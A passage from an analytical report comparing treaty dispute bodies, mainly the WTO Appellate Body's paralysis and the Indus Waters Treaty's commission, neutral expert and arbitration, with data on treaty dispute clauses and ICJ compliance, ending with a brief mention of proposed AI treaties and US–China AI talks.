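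One decision did have some of the effects of an interpretation, but only because judges gave it those effects. The agreement on technical standards requires a "reasonable interval" between publishing a product rule and enforcing it. In 2001 ministers meeting in Doha said this normally meant at least six months. Indonesia relied on that statement when it challenged an American ban on clove cigarettes, which had taken effect after three months. In 2012 the WTO's appeal judges held that the Doha decision was not an Article IX:2 interpretation, because the responsible council had made no recommendation. But they accepted it as a later agreement of the parties under Article 31(3)(a) of the Vienna Convention, and the United States lost on the point.

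### How the Appellate Body filled the gap

Because the members were unable to interpret the agreements, the dispute system did so instead. A government that believes another has broken the rules can ask for a panel, usually of three trade specialists. Until 2019, the losing side could appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing group of seven judges, three of whom heard each case. The resulting report became binding unless every WTO member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. That almost never happened, so the judges' interpretation was practically final.

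The governments had tried to limit this power. Under the dispute rules, rulings may not add to or reduce members' rights and obligations. But members had no workable way to reverse a ruling they thought broke this limit.

The dispute over "zeroing" shows why this mattered. Selling exports below their price in the home market is known as dumping, and the importing country may impose extra duties on them. If a firm charges $100 at home and makes two sales in the United States, one at $90 and one at $110, its average American price equals its home price, so the dumping margin is zero. American officials, however, counted the $10 shortfall on the first sale and treated the second as zero instead of minus $10. They would find $10 of dumping on $200 of sales, a margin of 5 per cent.

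In a series of cases from the early 2000s, the Appellate Body held that most uses of zeroing were illegal, mainly because the agreement refers to a margin for the product as a whole and requires a "fair comparison" of prices. The United States cited a special rule in the same agreement that required judges to uphold a national authority's method if it rested on one of several permissible readings. American negotiators had fought for that rule to protect such practices.

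The American position was stronger than its repeated losses suggest. The agreement does not mention zeroing, and in 2019 a panel departed from the Appellate Body's rulings and accepted zeroing in one situation. But the judges could not send a case back as too vague to decide, and most members that commented on zeroing supported the judges. The United States could in theory have asked for an interpretation under Article IX:2, but it would have needed 125 votes, many of them from countries whose exporters were paying the duties.

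Besides its complaint about zeroing, the United States accused the Appellate Body of treating its earlier decisions as binding precedent, deciding questions the parties had not raised, reviewing facts it should have left to the panels, and letting members finish cases after their terms had expired. Its clearest complaint was about the 90-day limit on appeals, which the judges regularly exceeded from 2011 without asking the parties to agree. Other governments shared several of these concerns but thought they could be fixed.

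### Paralysis since 2019

Filling a seat on the Appellate Body requires consensus. In 2016 the Obama administration blocked a second term for one member because it disliked some of his or her decisions. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment. The terms of two of the last three members ended on 10 December 2019, leaving too few to hear a case, and the last member left in November 2020. The Biden administration continued to block appointments.

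Panels still hear disputes, but a government that loses can stop the ruling from becoming binding by filing an appeal that nobody will hear. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void". In December 2022 panels ruled against US tariffs on steel and aluminium, and the United States itself filed such an appeal the following month. The WTO's legal affairs director, Jorge Castro, said there had been 25 of these appeals, including four in the past year, according to the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026).

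The system still works in part. The WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal* reported in March 2026 that members had filed 22 new disputes in two years. Members had adopted five panel reports without an appeal, and the governments concerned had resolved eight other disputes themselves. By then 61 members had joined an interim arrangement under which they send appeals against one another to arbitrators, but the arbitrators had decided only two appeals. The United States and India have not joined, and the arrangement is least useful when a government is determined to avoid a ruling.

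On 25 September 2026, the United States blocked the start of the selection process for the WTO Appellate Body for the hundredth time (McLoone, 2026, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*). WTO members have been discussing reform since 2022 (Trade β Blog, 2026, *TIMELINE*). Norway's ambassador, Petter Ølberg, said of the wider negotiations: "Are we stuck? Yes" (Trade β Blog, 2026, *WTO members regroup in struggle to revive negotiations after long hiatus*).

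Closing the appeal court has not made the members better at settling questions together. Since 1998 they had agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software downloads and films. At the Ministerial Conference in Cameroon in March 2026, they failed to reach consensus on an extension, and the agreement lapsed. Mail & Guardian reported that by May, 60 members had accepted a permanent ban on these duties among themselves.

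Governments nevertheless keep bringing cases. On 24 November 2026, WTO members considered Brazil's request for a panel on additional American duties (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). If a panel rules for Brazil while the Appellate Body still has no members, the United States can stall the case by filing an appeal that no one can hear.

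## The Indus Waters Treaty: a commission first, then experts and arbitrators

The Indus and several of its tributaries flow into Pakistan from Indian-held territory, and most of Pakistan's farming depends on them. After independence in 1947, the two countries argued over the water until the World Bank brokered the Indus Waters Treaty, which they signed on 19 September 1960. The treaty gave India the three eastern rivers (the Ravi, Beas and Sutlej) and Pakistan the three western ones (the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab), though India may make limited use of the western rivers upstream. Unlike the whaling convention, the treaty fixes the order in which the parties use its commission and its tribunals.

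Most disagreements have been about hydroelectric dams. On the western rivers, India may build run-of-river plants, which generate power from the river's flow and store little water. An annex limits the size of each reservoir and the position of the gates. Pakistan fears that a big reservoir with low gates would let India withhold water in the planting season or release a flood. India's engineers want low gates because Himalayan rivers carry a lot of silt, which fills a reservoir that has no outlet near the bottom. In 1978 India agreed to block the low outlets of its Salal dam to satisfy Pakistan, and the reservoir soon silted up.

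### Questions, differences and disputes

The World Bank summarises the treaty's procedure in three categories. A "question" goes to the Permanent Indus Commission, which has one commissioner from each country, normally a senior engineer. If the commissioners can't agree, the question becomes a "difference". The treaty lists 23 kinds of technical difference, including those over the design of a plant. Either commissioner can send one of these to a neutral expert, who must be an engineer. If the two governments don't agree on an expert, the World Bank appoints one.

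A difference that is not on the list becomes a "dispute". The governments must then try to negotiate, and either can demand a Court of Arbitration if it thinks the talks are failing. This temporary tribunal normally has seven members, two chosen by each side. Newspapers often confuse it with the Permanent Court of Arbitration, the institution in The Hague that serves as its secretariat. The treaty makes both the expert's decisions and the tribunal's awards binding.

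If the commissioners disagree about whether a difference is on the list, the expert decides. But the tribunal also decides whether it has authority to hear a case, and if one government wants an expert and the other wants a tribunal, the treaty gives nobody the power to choose between them. It only rules out arbitration over a difference while an expert is dealing with it.

### What the commissioners did

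The treaty requires the commissioners to meet at least once a year and to tour the rivers every five years, with extra tours if either commissioner asks. The two countries are supposed to exchange their daily readings of river levels and flows once a month. India also sent Pakistan flood data from 1 July to 10 October each year, which India's Ministry of Water Resources described as a gesture of goodwill.

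India must give Pakistan the design of a plant on a western river at least six months before construction starts, and Pakistan has three months to object. Some arguments ended at this stage. In 2010 Pakistan dropped its objections to two plants, Uri II and Chutak, after India supplied more data. That year the commissioners also closed a Pakistani complaint that India had held back too much of the Chenab while filling a new reservoir. But the two governments have never agreed on whether the Tulbul project, a barrage on the Jhelum, is lawful. India stopped work on it in 1987 after Pakistan objected.

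An article on the website of the Embassy of India, Thimphu (2026), calls the commission's role "mainly administrative and consultative". That describes its powers fairly, since the two commissioners can settle something only by agreeing, but it understates how useful the commission's routine was. Both countries honoured the treaty through three wars and several smaller conflicts, according to Khaleej Times' *India rejects tribunal decision on India-Pakistan water sharing treaty* (2026). The treaty had already divided the rivers, which probably helped because the commissioners seldom had to bargain over shares.

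By May 2022 the commission had met 118 times, nearly twice a year on average. But it did not meet between August 2018 and March 2021, despite the requirement to meet every year. The 2022 meeting in New Delhi seems to have been the last.

### Baglihar: an engineer decides

India sent Pakistan the design of the Baglihar plant on the Chenab in 1992 and began building in 1999. Years of talks failed, and in January 2005 Pakistan asked the World Bank for a neutral expert, the first under the treaty. The Bank appointed Raymond Lafitte, a Swiss engineer, in May, and he gave his decision in February 2007.

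Pakistan argued that the dam should have no spillway gates, and that its wall was too high, its turbine intakes too low and its reservoir too big. Lafitte accepted the gates and the low outlets because modern engineers would use them to control floods and silt. But he cut the usable storage from 37.5 to 32.56 million cubic metres, raised the intakes by three metres and lowered the top of the dam by 1.5 metres. Both governments claimed victory. India opened the first stage of the plant in 2008, and the finished reservoir has the storage that Lafitte allowed.

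### Kishenganga: arbitrators decide

The Kishenganga plant takes water from a tributary of the Jhelum and sends it through a tunnel to a power station elsewhere in the Jhelum basin. The water still reaches Pakistan, but it bypasses a stretch of the tributary where Pakistan was building its own plant. Pakistan asked whether India was allowed to divert the water at all. It also asked whether India was allowed to flush out silt by lowering a reservoir below its "dead storage" level, the level below which water is not available for generating power. The second question was partly a response to Baglihar, where Lafitte had approved of flushing.

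The arbitration ran from 17 May 2010 to 20 December 2013, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Kishenganga Arbitration (Pakistan v. India)*. India took part throughout. In September 2011 the arbitrators temporarily stopped some of India's construction in the riverbed but let India keep building elsewhere at its own risk. The *Award in the Arbitration regarding the Indus Waters Kishenganga* notes that, under the treaty, such a halt need only be "necessary". Pakistan did not have to prove urgency and irreparable injury, as it would have before the International Court of Justice.

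The arbitrators let India divert the water but required it to leave at least nine cubic metres a second flowing below the dam. They sided with Pakistan on flushing, ruling that India may not lower the reservoirs of future plants below dead storage except in an unforeseen emergency. This went against Lafitte's reasoning, but the arbitrators treated his decision as binding only for Baglihar.

India opened the plant in May 2018. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether India has always released the minimum flow, because the data went through the commissioners. The award also allowed either government to ask the commission to reconsider the minimum flow seven years after the diversion began. That was in about 2025, when the commission was no longer meeting.

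### Ratle: both procedures at once

Pakistan had further objections to Kishenganga's design, and to Ratle, an 850-megawatt plant that India planned on the Chenab. One objection concerned "pondage", the water a plant stores above dead storage so that it can generate more power when demand is high. The treaty caps pondage at twice what the plant needs for its steady dry-season output.

Suppose the river brings 100 cubic metres a second in the dry season. A plant that runs evenly all day needs no pondage. If it shuts for twelve hours and uses the saved water in the other twelve, it has to store 4.3 million cubic metres. With turbines big enough to use a whole day's water in six hours, it would have to store about 6.5 million. So a larger assumed capacity can justify a larger reservoir, which gives India more control over the river. An engineer can do this calculation, but the parties first have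 to settle the legal question of which assumptions the treaty allows.

Pakistan's commissioner first sought a neutral expert in 2015, then withdrew the request. On 19 August 2016 Pakistan asked for a Court of Arbitration instead. India asked for a neutral expert on 4 October, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Revisiting the Indus Waters Treaty*. The World Bank, which had a part in setting up both, feared contradictory rulings and paused the two processes that December. It let both go ahead only after six years, according to The Wire's *India refuses to recognise Court of Arbitrations order that favours Pakistan*. During the pause, India opened Kishenganga and started building Ratle. In October 2022 the Bank appointed Michel Lino, a French dam engineer, as the neutral expert.

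India took part in Lino's proceedings but boycotted the arbitration and named no arbitrators, so the tribunal has five members instead of seven. India objected, among other things, that no "dispute" had arisen and that an expert was already dealing with the matter (Linklaters, *Permanent Court of Arbitration considers its competence*). Its foreign ministry said that the treaty "does not provide for parallel proceedings on the same set of issues" (quoted in the Indian magazine Swarajya). India's former commissioner argued against the tribunal in more detail (Saxena 2023, in *Indus Waters Treaty 1960*).

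On 6 July 2023 the arbitrators ruled that they were competent to hear the case. They reasoned that a difference has to go to an expert only if a commissioner has asked for one, and no such request was pending when Pakistan started the arbitration. The treaty's wording supports them, but their reading rewards whichever government files first, which the drafters of a three-step procedure probably did not want. India's complaint was reasonable, but it would have been stronger if India had argued it in person, because the treaty lets the tribunal decide its own competence.

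In January 2025 Lino ruled that he had jurisdiction too. He and the arbitrators have so far avoided conflict because the arbitrators have mostly interpreted the treaty in general terms, while Lino is examining the two designs.

### The treaty "in abeyance"

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied any role. The next day India announced it was holding the treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably" gave up its support for cross-border terrorism. The Tribune's *'Illegal body'* repeats this condition. The two countries fought for four days in May.

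The treaty has no provision for abeyance and remains in force until both governments ratify another treaty to end it. India nonetheless stopped the exchange of river data. When floods threatened in August 2025, it warned Pakistan through its embassy in Islamabad instead of through the commissioners.

India also asked Lino to put his work on hold. He refused, because agreeing would have let one party decide when the proceedings stopped and resumed. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings* (2026) records that India then withdrew from the case, which it had started. Only months earlier, India had assured Lino that it was aware of "the binding effect of a final decision". Pakistan presented its case in Vienna in November 2025, and nobody appeared for India. India's withdrawal weakens its claim that it objected only to the wrong kind of tribunal.

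The arbitrators also continued, holding in June 2025 that the abeyance did not end their competence. India replied that it was "no longer bound to perform any of its obligations" while the abeyance lasted (Dawn's *The Hague court delivers major blow to India’s IWT suspension*). In August the arbitrators ruled that India must generally "let flow" the western rivers for Pakistan's unrestricted use (Dawn's *Govt hails Hague court’s award saying India must ‘let flow’ waters* (2025)). In May 2026 they ruled on how to calculate maximum pondage, and India called that award "null and void" (ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty in abeyance, India rejects latest arbitration award* (2026)).

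On 31 August 2026 they decided unanimously that the treaty was still fully in force. Since India had not appeared, they took its arguments from its letters and public statements. ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026) sets out the grounds they considered:

| Possible ground for abeyance | Why the arbitrators rejected it |
|---|---|
| India's sovereignty | No rule lets a state suspend a treaty on this ground |
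| Pakistan would not renegotiate | The treaty creates no duty to renegotiate, and Pakistan had shown some willingness |
| Pakistan kept objecting to Indian plants and starting cases | The treaty allows both |
| Pakistan sponsored terrorism | Even if true, this would not breach a treaty about water, and it had not stopped India from building plants |
| Population, energy needs, dam technology, climate and security had changed | The changes were foreseeable, not central to the original consent, or did not radically alter India's duties |
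| Armed conflict | None existed at the time, and this kind of treaty would continue during one |
| A countermeasure against Pakistan | India had not met the conditions, and the abeyance disabled the treaty's own dispute procedures |

The answer on terrorism will satisfy few Indians, but it follows the ordinary rule that a material breach means a breach of the treaty itself. If a government could suspend a treaty over any serious wrong by the other party, few treaties between enemies would last.

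The same day, the arbitrators told India not to concrete Ratle's dam wall and power intake above certain levels until 90 days after Lino's decision. Lino could not order this himself. In April 2025 he had turned down Pakistan's request for a pause in the work, although he expected that India might finish concreting the spillway and intakes before he ruled. He could only warn that India might have to alter finished work. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 22* (2026) explains that only a Court of Arbitration can order interim measures, even to protect an expert's proceedings, so on paper the second procedure filled a gap in the first.

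India rejected the award within hours and said it would not affect its projects. Lino had planned to issue his final decision in January 2027, but it is now due in July 2027, almost eleven years after Pakistan started the arbitration.

### Engineers, arbitrators and the limits of both

Indian officials argue that Pakistan used the treaty's procedures to obstruct plants that the treaty permits. Pakistan loses little by objecting, while the resulting delay can deprive India of electricity for years. Indian officials also want to renegotiate the treaty, which predates modern dam design and India's present demand for power. Ajay Bisaria, a former Indian envoy to Pakistan, told the German broadcaster DW that holding the treaty in abeyance gives India "a new point of leverage" over terrorism.

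Pakistan answers that a downstream country has to object before a dam is built, because afterwards it can only complain. Its government called the August award an important affirmation of the treaty's legal validity, according to the Bangladeshi newspaper Daily Observer (2026). The history of Kishenganga and Ratle supports Pakistan's point about timing, since India could keep building during the six-year pause.

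The commission gave both countries regular river data, flood warnings and an easy way to deal with small plants, none of which a tribunal supplied. It also let a government change a design or drop an objection without losing a case. But it could not settle disputes over dams that both sides cared a great deal about. Lafitte and the Kishenganga arbitrators could decide those disputes, and India built its plants under their rulings even though it had lost on some points. Both rulings were easier for India to accept because they left it with plants it could use. The later rulings offered India much less, and by then it had concluded that the treaty itself was a bad bargain.

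India cannot yet do much with its freedom from the treaty, because large-scale storage or diversion of the western rivers is still years away (Vatsa (2026), in *India-Pakistan Water Row*). India's lack of big reservoirs probably protects Pakistan's supply better than the awards do. But Pakistani officials have reported unusual changes in river flows, and on 2 November 2026 the chairman of Pakistan's Senate said any attempt to block or divert its share would be an "act of war" (Arab News' *Pakistan won’t allow water to be used as ‘instrument of geopolitical pressure,’* (2026)). Without data from India, Pakistan cannot easily tell a deliberate release from a change in the weather, which is the kind of question the commissioners used to answer.

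On 20 November, India's foreign ministry said its position had not changed at all, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala's *एससीओ सभ्यता संवाद* (2026). Pakistan's climate minister, Musadik Malik, was in Delhi that day for a regional forum. He was the first Pakistani minister India had invited since the fighting of May 2025. Two days later, he said he was ready to discuss the treaty if India formally invited him to talks, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Nhân Dân's *Pakistan đề nghị Ấn Độ thảo luận về Hiệp ước*.

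## What the cases share, where they differ, and how courts compare

The Indus treaty gave India and Pakistan a commission, a neutral expert and arbitrators, and India has stopped cooperating with all three. Most of the other treaties gave their parties fewer options.

| Body | Members and votes needed | Power to interpret | Power to adjust | Source of facts | Time limits | Publicity | Route to a court | Hardest dispute |
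|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty commission | 2; both must agree | Joint statements | Procedures | Each side's own intelligence | None for replies | Private unless both consent | None | Krasnoyarsk radar: open for six years, until Moscow conceded |
| INF commission | 2 at first; all must agree | Joint statements | Technical measures | Inspections until 2001, then intelligence | None for replies | Private | None | 9M729 missile: no progress, and the treaty ended |
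| New START commission | 2; both must agree | Joint statements | Technical rules | Inspections, data exchange, satellites | A few technical deadlines | Talks private, agreements public | None | Suspension in 2023: Russia refused to meet |
| OPCW | 193; two-thirds (28 of 41 in the Council) | By vote | Control lists and technical rules | Its own inspectors | Strict: days or hours | Decisions public | ICJ, if both sides agree | Syria: lost its vote but kept hidden stocks |
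| IAEA Board | 35; usually a simple majority | By vote, though contested | None over existing agreements | Its own inspectors | None for a finding | Resolutions public | Arbitrators for most disputes | Iran: Board found a breach, then inspectors lost access |
| Ozone meeting of parties | 198; two-thirds plus a majority of each group | By decision | Limits, binding on all | National reports, expert panels, outside scientists | Six months before an adjustment binds | Open to observers | ICJ or arbitration, if both accept | Russia's missed deadline: production ended five years late, with foreign money |
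| Whaling Commission | 89; three-quarters for limits | Recommendations only | Limits, with an opt-out | National data, Scientific Committee | 90 days to object | Open to observers | ICJ, between states that accept it | Research whaling: Japan lost in court and later left |
| NAFTA commission | 3; consensus | Binding on tribunals | Little | Evidence in each case | None | Notes public | Arbitrators, at an investor's request | "Fair" treatment: tribunals applied the notes but still disagreed |
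| WTO members | 166; three-quarters to interpret | Binding, but never used | Little | Evidence in each case | 90 days for appeals, often missed | Rulings public | Panels; no appeals since 2019 | Appellate Body: one member blocked all appointments |
| Indus commission | 2; both must agree | Joint decisions | Little | Shared river data and tours | Three months to object to a plant | Private | Neutral expert or arbitrators | Ratle: India rejects the arbitrators' awards |

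### When the members disagree

The bodies differ most in what happens when their members can't agree. A two-party commission does nothing, which favors whichever government prefers the status quo. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless 31 Council members vote to stop it. WTO rulings are similarly binding unless every member rejects them. But appointments to the Appellate Body require consensus, so the United States was able to disable appeals on its own by blocking appointments.

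A deadline's effect also depends on what happens when it expires. Russia met its ten-day deadline over the Navalny poisoning with an answer that did not address the questions. By contrast, a government that does not object to a new whaling limit within 90 days must obey it.

Voting lets a body act even when one government objects, but the outvoted government may then stop cooperating. Japan left the Whaling Commission, and Iran shut out nuclear inspectors. This has mostly not happened under the ozone treaty, perhaps because its members have never used their power to vote.

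The bodies have a better record at adjusting rules than at settling disputes. None could openly impose a new kind of duty without new consent, and the successful adjustments were to numbers, lists and procedures. Independent evidence also helped, but less than expected. Inspectors' evidence let the OPCW and the IAEA reach findings against Syria and Iran, but neither government yielded. Measurements of CFC-11 in the air were more effective because China could close illegal factories without admitting wrongdoing by the state.

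### How often treaties provide for disputes

These treaties are well known and may not be typical. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos drew a random sample from the UN Treaty Series, where governments register their agreements. *What's Left Out and Why* (Koremenos 2012) describes 234 agreements: 103 on economics, 43 on the environment, 41 on human rights and 47 on security. She excluded agreements between one state and an international organisation, and those that only carried out or extended an earlier agreement.

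An earlier paper, Koremenos (2009), in *The Continent of International Law*, explains the method. At least two trained coders independently answered more than 500 questions about each text, and they typically disagreed on about 4 per cent of the answers. Other researchers judged what problem the governments had been trying to solve, so nobody could infer the problem from the clauses meant to solve it.

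*(Re)discovering the continent* (Koremenos, 2016) reports that only about half of the agreements have any clause on disputes. The share is under a third for environmental agreements and about twice as high for human rights agreements. Some of these clauses only encourage friendly negotiations, so fewer than half of the agreements provide for a court. The average agreement also creates no intergovernmental body, so even a weak standing commission is more than most treaties offer.

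About 17 per cent of security agreements mention punishment, compared with 33 per cent of the whole sample and 46 per cent of economic agreements. The security figure is only a rough guide because it represents just eight agreements. But 63 per cent of disarmament agreements give an international organisation a part in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements.

Security agreements are also fairly precise. In *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy*, Koremenos and Hong (2012) rated 36 per cent of them "very precise", compared with 15 per cent of human rights agreements. They use New START to explain why. If two rivals promise only to "reduce" their missiles, one that cuts far more than the other may end up worse off than with no treaty, so both need exact numbers. By contrast, a country that bans child labour below the age of 18 loses little if another sets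 the age at 15.

Precise rules can also substitute for a court. Koremenos found that the more precise an agreement is, the less likely it is to delegate disputes to an international body. New START fits this pattern, with detailed rules and no court. The ABM Treaty is an exception, since it also had no court but left the phrase "tested in an ABM mode" undefined.

Guzman's *The Cost of Credibility* gives another reason governments avoid compulsory dispute clauses. Such a clause means that a violation does more harm to the violator's reputation, so the parties are more likely to comply. But when a violation does happen, the parties are worse off overall, because the damage to one government's reputation is of little use to the other side. In a contract case, by contrast, the loser pays money to the winner.

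The sample shows what governments wrote down, which may differ from what they do. For example, the ICJ clauses covering the OPCW and the IAEA would count as dispute clauses, although nobody has used them.

### The great powers and compulsory jurisdiction

*The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2025) counts 74 states that accept the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction. States accept it by filing declarations, as Australia and Japan had before the whaling case. Britain is the only permanent member of the UN Security Council among the 74.

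The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction after the court decided in 1984 that it could hear Nicaragua's complaint about American support for rebels there. It has since left two agreements that gave the ICJ jurisdiction over consular and diplomatic disputes. It left the first in 2005, after the ICJ ruled that American courts had to review the sentences of Mexican prisoners whom the police had not told of their right to consular help. President George W. Bush ordered state courts to comply, but the Supreme Court held that the ruling was not directly enforceable in the United States, and Texas executed one of the men. The United States still defends itself when another treaty gives the ICJ jurisdiction, as it did in a case that Iran partly won in 2023.

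Russia has never accepted the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction, but in 1989 the Soviet Union dropped its objections to the ICJ clauses in several human rights treaties, including the Genocide Convention. Ukraine used the Genocide Convention's clause to sue Russia two days after the invasion of February 2022. Webb's *Patience and Perseverance* records that the judges ordered Russia to suspend its military operations, and that a Kremlin spokesman replied that the ICJ needed both parties' consent and "there can be no consent here".

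In 1972 China disowned the previous government's acceptance of the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction, and it usually opts out of ICJ clauses when it joins a treaty. It boycotted the Philippines' arbitration over the South China Sea and called the 2016 award "null and void". But it has fought dozens of cases at the WTO and joined the interim arrangement for appeals. The United States also litigated there often. Both governments have been more willing to face judges over tariffs than over territory or weapons.

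China prefers negotiation, with outside help if necessary. On 30 May 2025, 33 states signed a convention in Hong Kong to create the International Organization for Mediation, which China had promoted. A mediator helps the parties reach a settlement but can't impose one, and a government has to agree before mediation starts. The organisation is therefore closer to a commission helped by an outsider than to a court. A great power gives up very little by taking part, which probably explains both why the organisation appeals to China and why it can do little when one side refuses to compromise.

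### Nuclear disarmament before the ICJ

In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, a Pacific country where the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons, filed claims in court against all nine nuclear-armed states. It argued that they had failed to negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires of its parties, and that customary law imposed the same duty on those outside the treaty.

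Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted compulsory jurisdiction. The other six did not consent, so their cases never began.

On 5 October 2016 the judges dismissed the remaining three cases without considering whether anyone had broken the law. The ICJ can decide only an existing "dispute", and the majority held that one exists only if the government being sued knew, or could not have been unaware, that the other side opposed its views. The Marshall Islands had criticised the nuclear states at an international conference two months before it sued, but the majority found the statement too general to put any particular government on notice. The votes were nine to seven for India and for Pakistan. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it.

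The majority applied the reasonable requirement of fair warning very strictly, since the two sides clearly disagreed by the time of the hearings. The Marshall Islands could in principle have sent Britain a letter and sued again, but in February 2017 Britain excluded disputes about nuclear weapons from its declaration unless the other four nuclear powers recognised by the treaty also took part. Japan had protected its whaling from a second lawsuit in much the same way.

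A commission might have helped the Marshall Islands at the first stage. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention or the Indus treaty, a government can ask a formal question and get a reply, which creates a record of exactly what the two sides disagree about. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no such procedure for complaints about disarmament.

### How often governments obey, and how long they wait

Governments usually carry out ICJ judgments, though perhaps less reliably than before. A study by Colter Paulson, cited by Garay and colleagues, found apparent full compliance with 80 per cent of decisions from 1946 to 1987 and 60 per cent from 1987 to 2004. Compliance with provisional measures, the temporary orders that judges issue while a case is pending, is around 50 per cent and falling. The Security Council has the power to enforce judgments but has never used it.

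Webb looked at 20 more recent judgments, five of which required no action. Of the other 15, Webb counts full compliance with five, partial compliance with four and none with four, which leaves two unclassified. Some of these labels are debatable. Webb counts no compliance with the whaling judgment because Japan started a new research programme, but Japan did end the programme that the judges had ruled against. Webb also counts no compliance in Iran's 2023 case, although the two governments had only had a few months to negotiate compensation.

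Compliance is better in disputes over boundaries and the sea. *Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions on Territorial, River, and Maritime Issues*, a count on the political scientist Paul Hensel's website, covers 29 rulings by the ICJ and its predecessor. Governments carried out 25 at once and three after an appeal. Tribunals under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea have done about as well. Webb examined 15 of their final judgments and found apparent compliance with all but the South China Sea award. Even Russia, which boycotted a Dutch case over the seizure of a Greenpeace ship, later agreed on a settlement. Webb suggests that many of these disputes were technical and involved a single issue.

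High success rates may also reflect which cases reach a judge. *Facing a Blow to Sovereignty* (2018) repeats the legal scholar Yuval Shany's objection that governments may bring only the easy ones. This makes it risky to compare the ICJ's success rate with that of an arms control commission, which has to deal with whatever worries the two sides.

Judgments take years. The whaling case took three years and ten months from application to judgment. Peru and Chile waited six years for a ruling on their sea border, and Somalia and Kenya waited seven. India's case about a prisoner on death row in Pakistan took just over two years. Compensation can take much longer. The Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Uganda in 1999 and won in 2005, but the judges did not set the amount until 2022. Provisional measures are faster, and Ukraine got its order against Russia in 18 days.

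### The case for courts

Supporters of courts argue that judges can make neutral findings, give reasons, protect weak states and end a stalemate. The whaling case supports most of this. The Scientific Committee had argued for years over Japan's research. The judges settled the legal question using evidence both sides had tested in public, and they published their reasons. By contrast, even American senators had trouble finding out why a complaint in the ABM Treaty's commission had ended as it did.

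But reasons can cause trouble too, because later judges may follow them. That was one of the American complaints about the WTO's Appellate Body.

Courts have protected weaker states against neighbours of modest power. Nicaragua paid Costa Rica for environmental damage within weeks of the judgment, and Uganda has started paying the Congo in yearly instalments of $65 million. Courts have done much less against great powers, as the cases brought by the Philippines and the Marshall Islands show. Garay and colleagues propose allowing every state to take countermeasures against a government that defies the ICJ. That would give the winners more allies, but few governments would want to penalise China or the United States over another state's case.

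A judgment doesn't always end the dispute either. In 1997 the ICJ told Hungary and Slovakia to negotiate over an unfinished dam project on the Danube. The talks broke down, and Slovakia asked for a second judgment in 1998. It dropped the request in 2017, when negotiations were still moving slowly. Other governments have set up commissions to carry out a ruling. Chile and Peru both disliked parts of their ruling and created a joint body to work out the most sensitive points. Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire announced a joint committee less than a month after a tribunal drew their sea boundary.

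### The case for commissions

Commissions are supposed to offer expertise, secrecy, speed and consent. The argument from expertise holds up well. Few judges could have written the rules on missile telemetry, and the ICJ was able to decide the whaling case partly because it declined to define scientific research. But tribunals can appoint experts, and the Indus treaty goes further by letting an engineer decide.

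Secrecy helped with the SA-5 radar, which the Soviet Union could quietly switch off, but not with Krasnoyarsk or the 9M729 missile. It also made it easy for opponents to claim that officials were hiding violations.

Commissions are fast only when their governments agree, which weakens the argument from speed. Two commissioners can then change a rule in a day, and New START's extra time for telemetry talks took effect on signature. When governments don't agree, nothing forces them to decide. The INF commission went thirteen years without meeting, and the definition of testing in an ABM mode took thirteen years to complete, longer than any of the ICJ cases above took to reach judgment.

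The main strength of commissions is that they act by consent. Governments mostly followed what they had agreed in these bodies without enforcement. A commission may also be the only body available for a treaty between great powers that refuse compulsory jurisdiction. The drawback is that any party can block a decision that goes against it. Courts also need consent, but governments can give it years before a case arises, when they do not yet know which side they will be on.

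### Bad relations or bad institutions?

Most of the hardest disputes ended badly after relations between the governments had collapsed, so the institutions may seem to have hardly mattered. Russia stopped attending New START's commission while the United States was arming Ukraine against it. The Indus commission had survived three wars, but India abandoned it after the Pahalgam attack.

Events in 2017 suggest that political relations aren't the whole explanation. The United States and Russia were on bad terms that year, and the INF commission made no progress on the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile. Yet the two governments signed two agreements in New START's commission, in April and October. Changing the rules on radiation detectors required little of either side, while settling the INF dispute would have required Russia to give up a weapon it had already built. The ABM Treaty's commission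 likewise completed its rule on simultaneous tests in 1985, at a low point in the Cold War, while the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar went on.

A court would probably not have saved the treaties in the worst cases. Judges could have declared Russia's suspension of New START unlawful, but Russia had already ignored a court order to halt its invasion of Ukraine. In August 2026 arbitrators ruled that the Indus treaty was still fully in force, and India rejected the decision within hours.

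In other cases, the design of the institution caused much of the damage. The United States was on good terms with many of the WTO members that wanted to keep the Appellate Body, but the consensus rule still let it shut down appeals. India and Pakistan would have distrusted each other under any treaty, but a clear rule on whether an expert or a tribunal came first might have saved most of the six years they lost over Ratle.

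## Bodies proposed for AI agreements and the US–China dialogue

No treaty yet limits how powerful an AI system a government or company may build, so there is no commission to interpret or update one. Several groups have proposed such treaties, and one has drafted a full text. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks about AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other.

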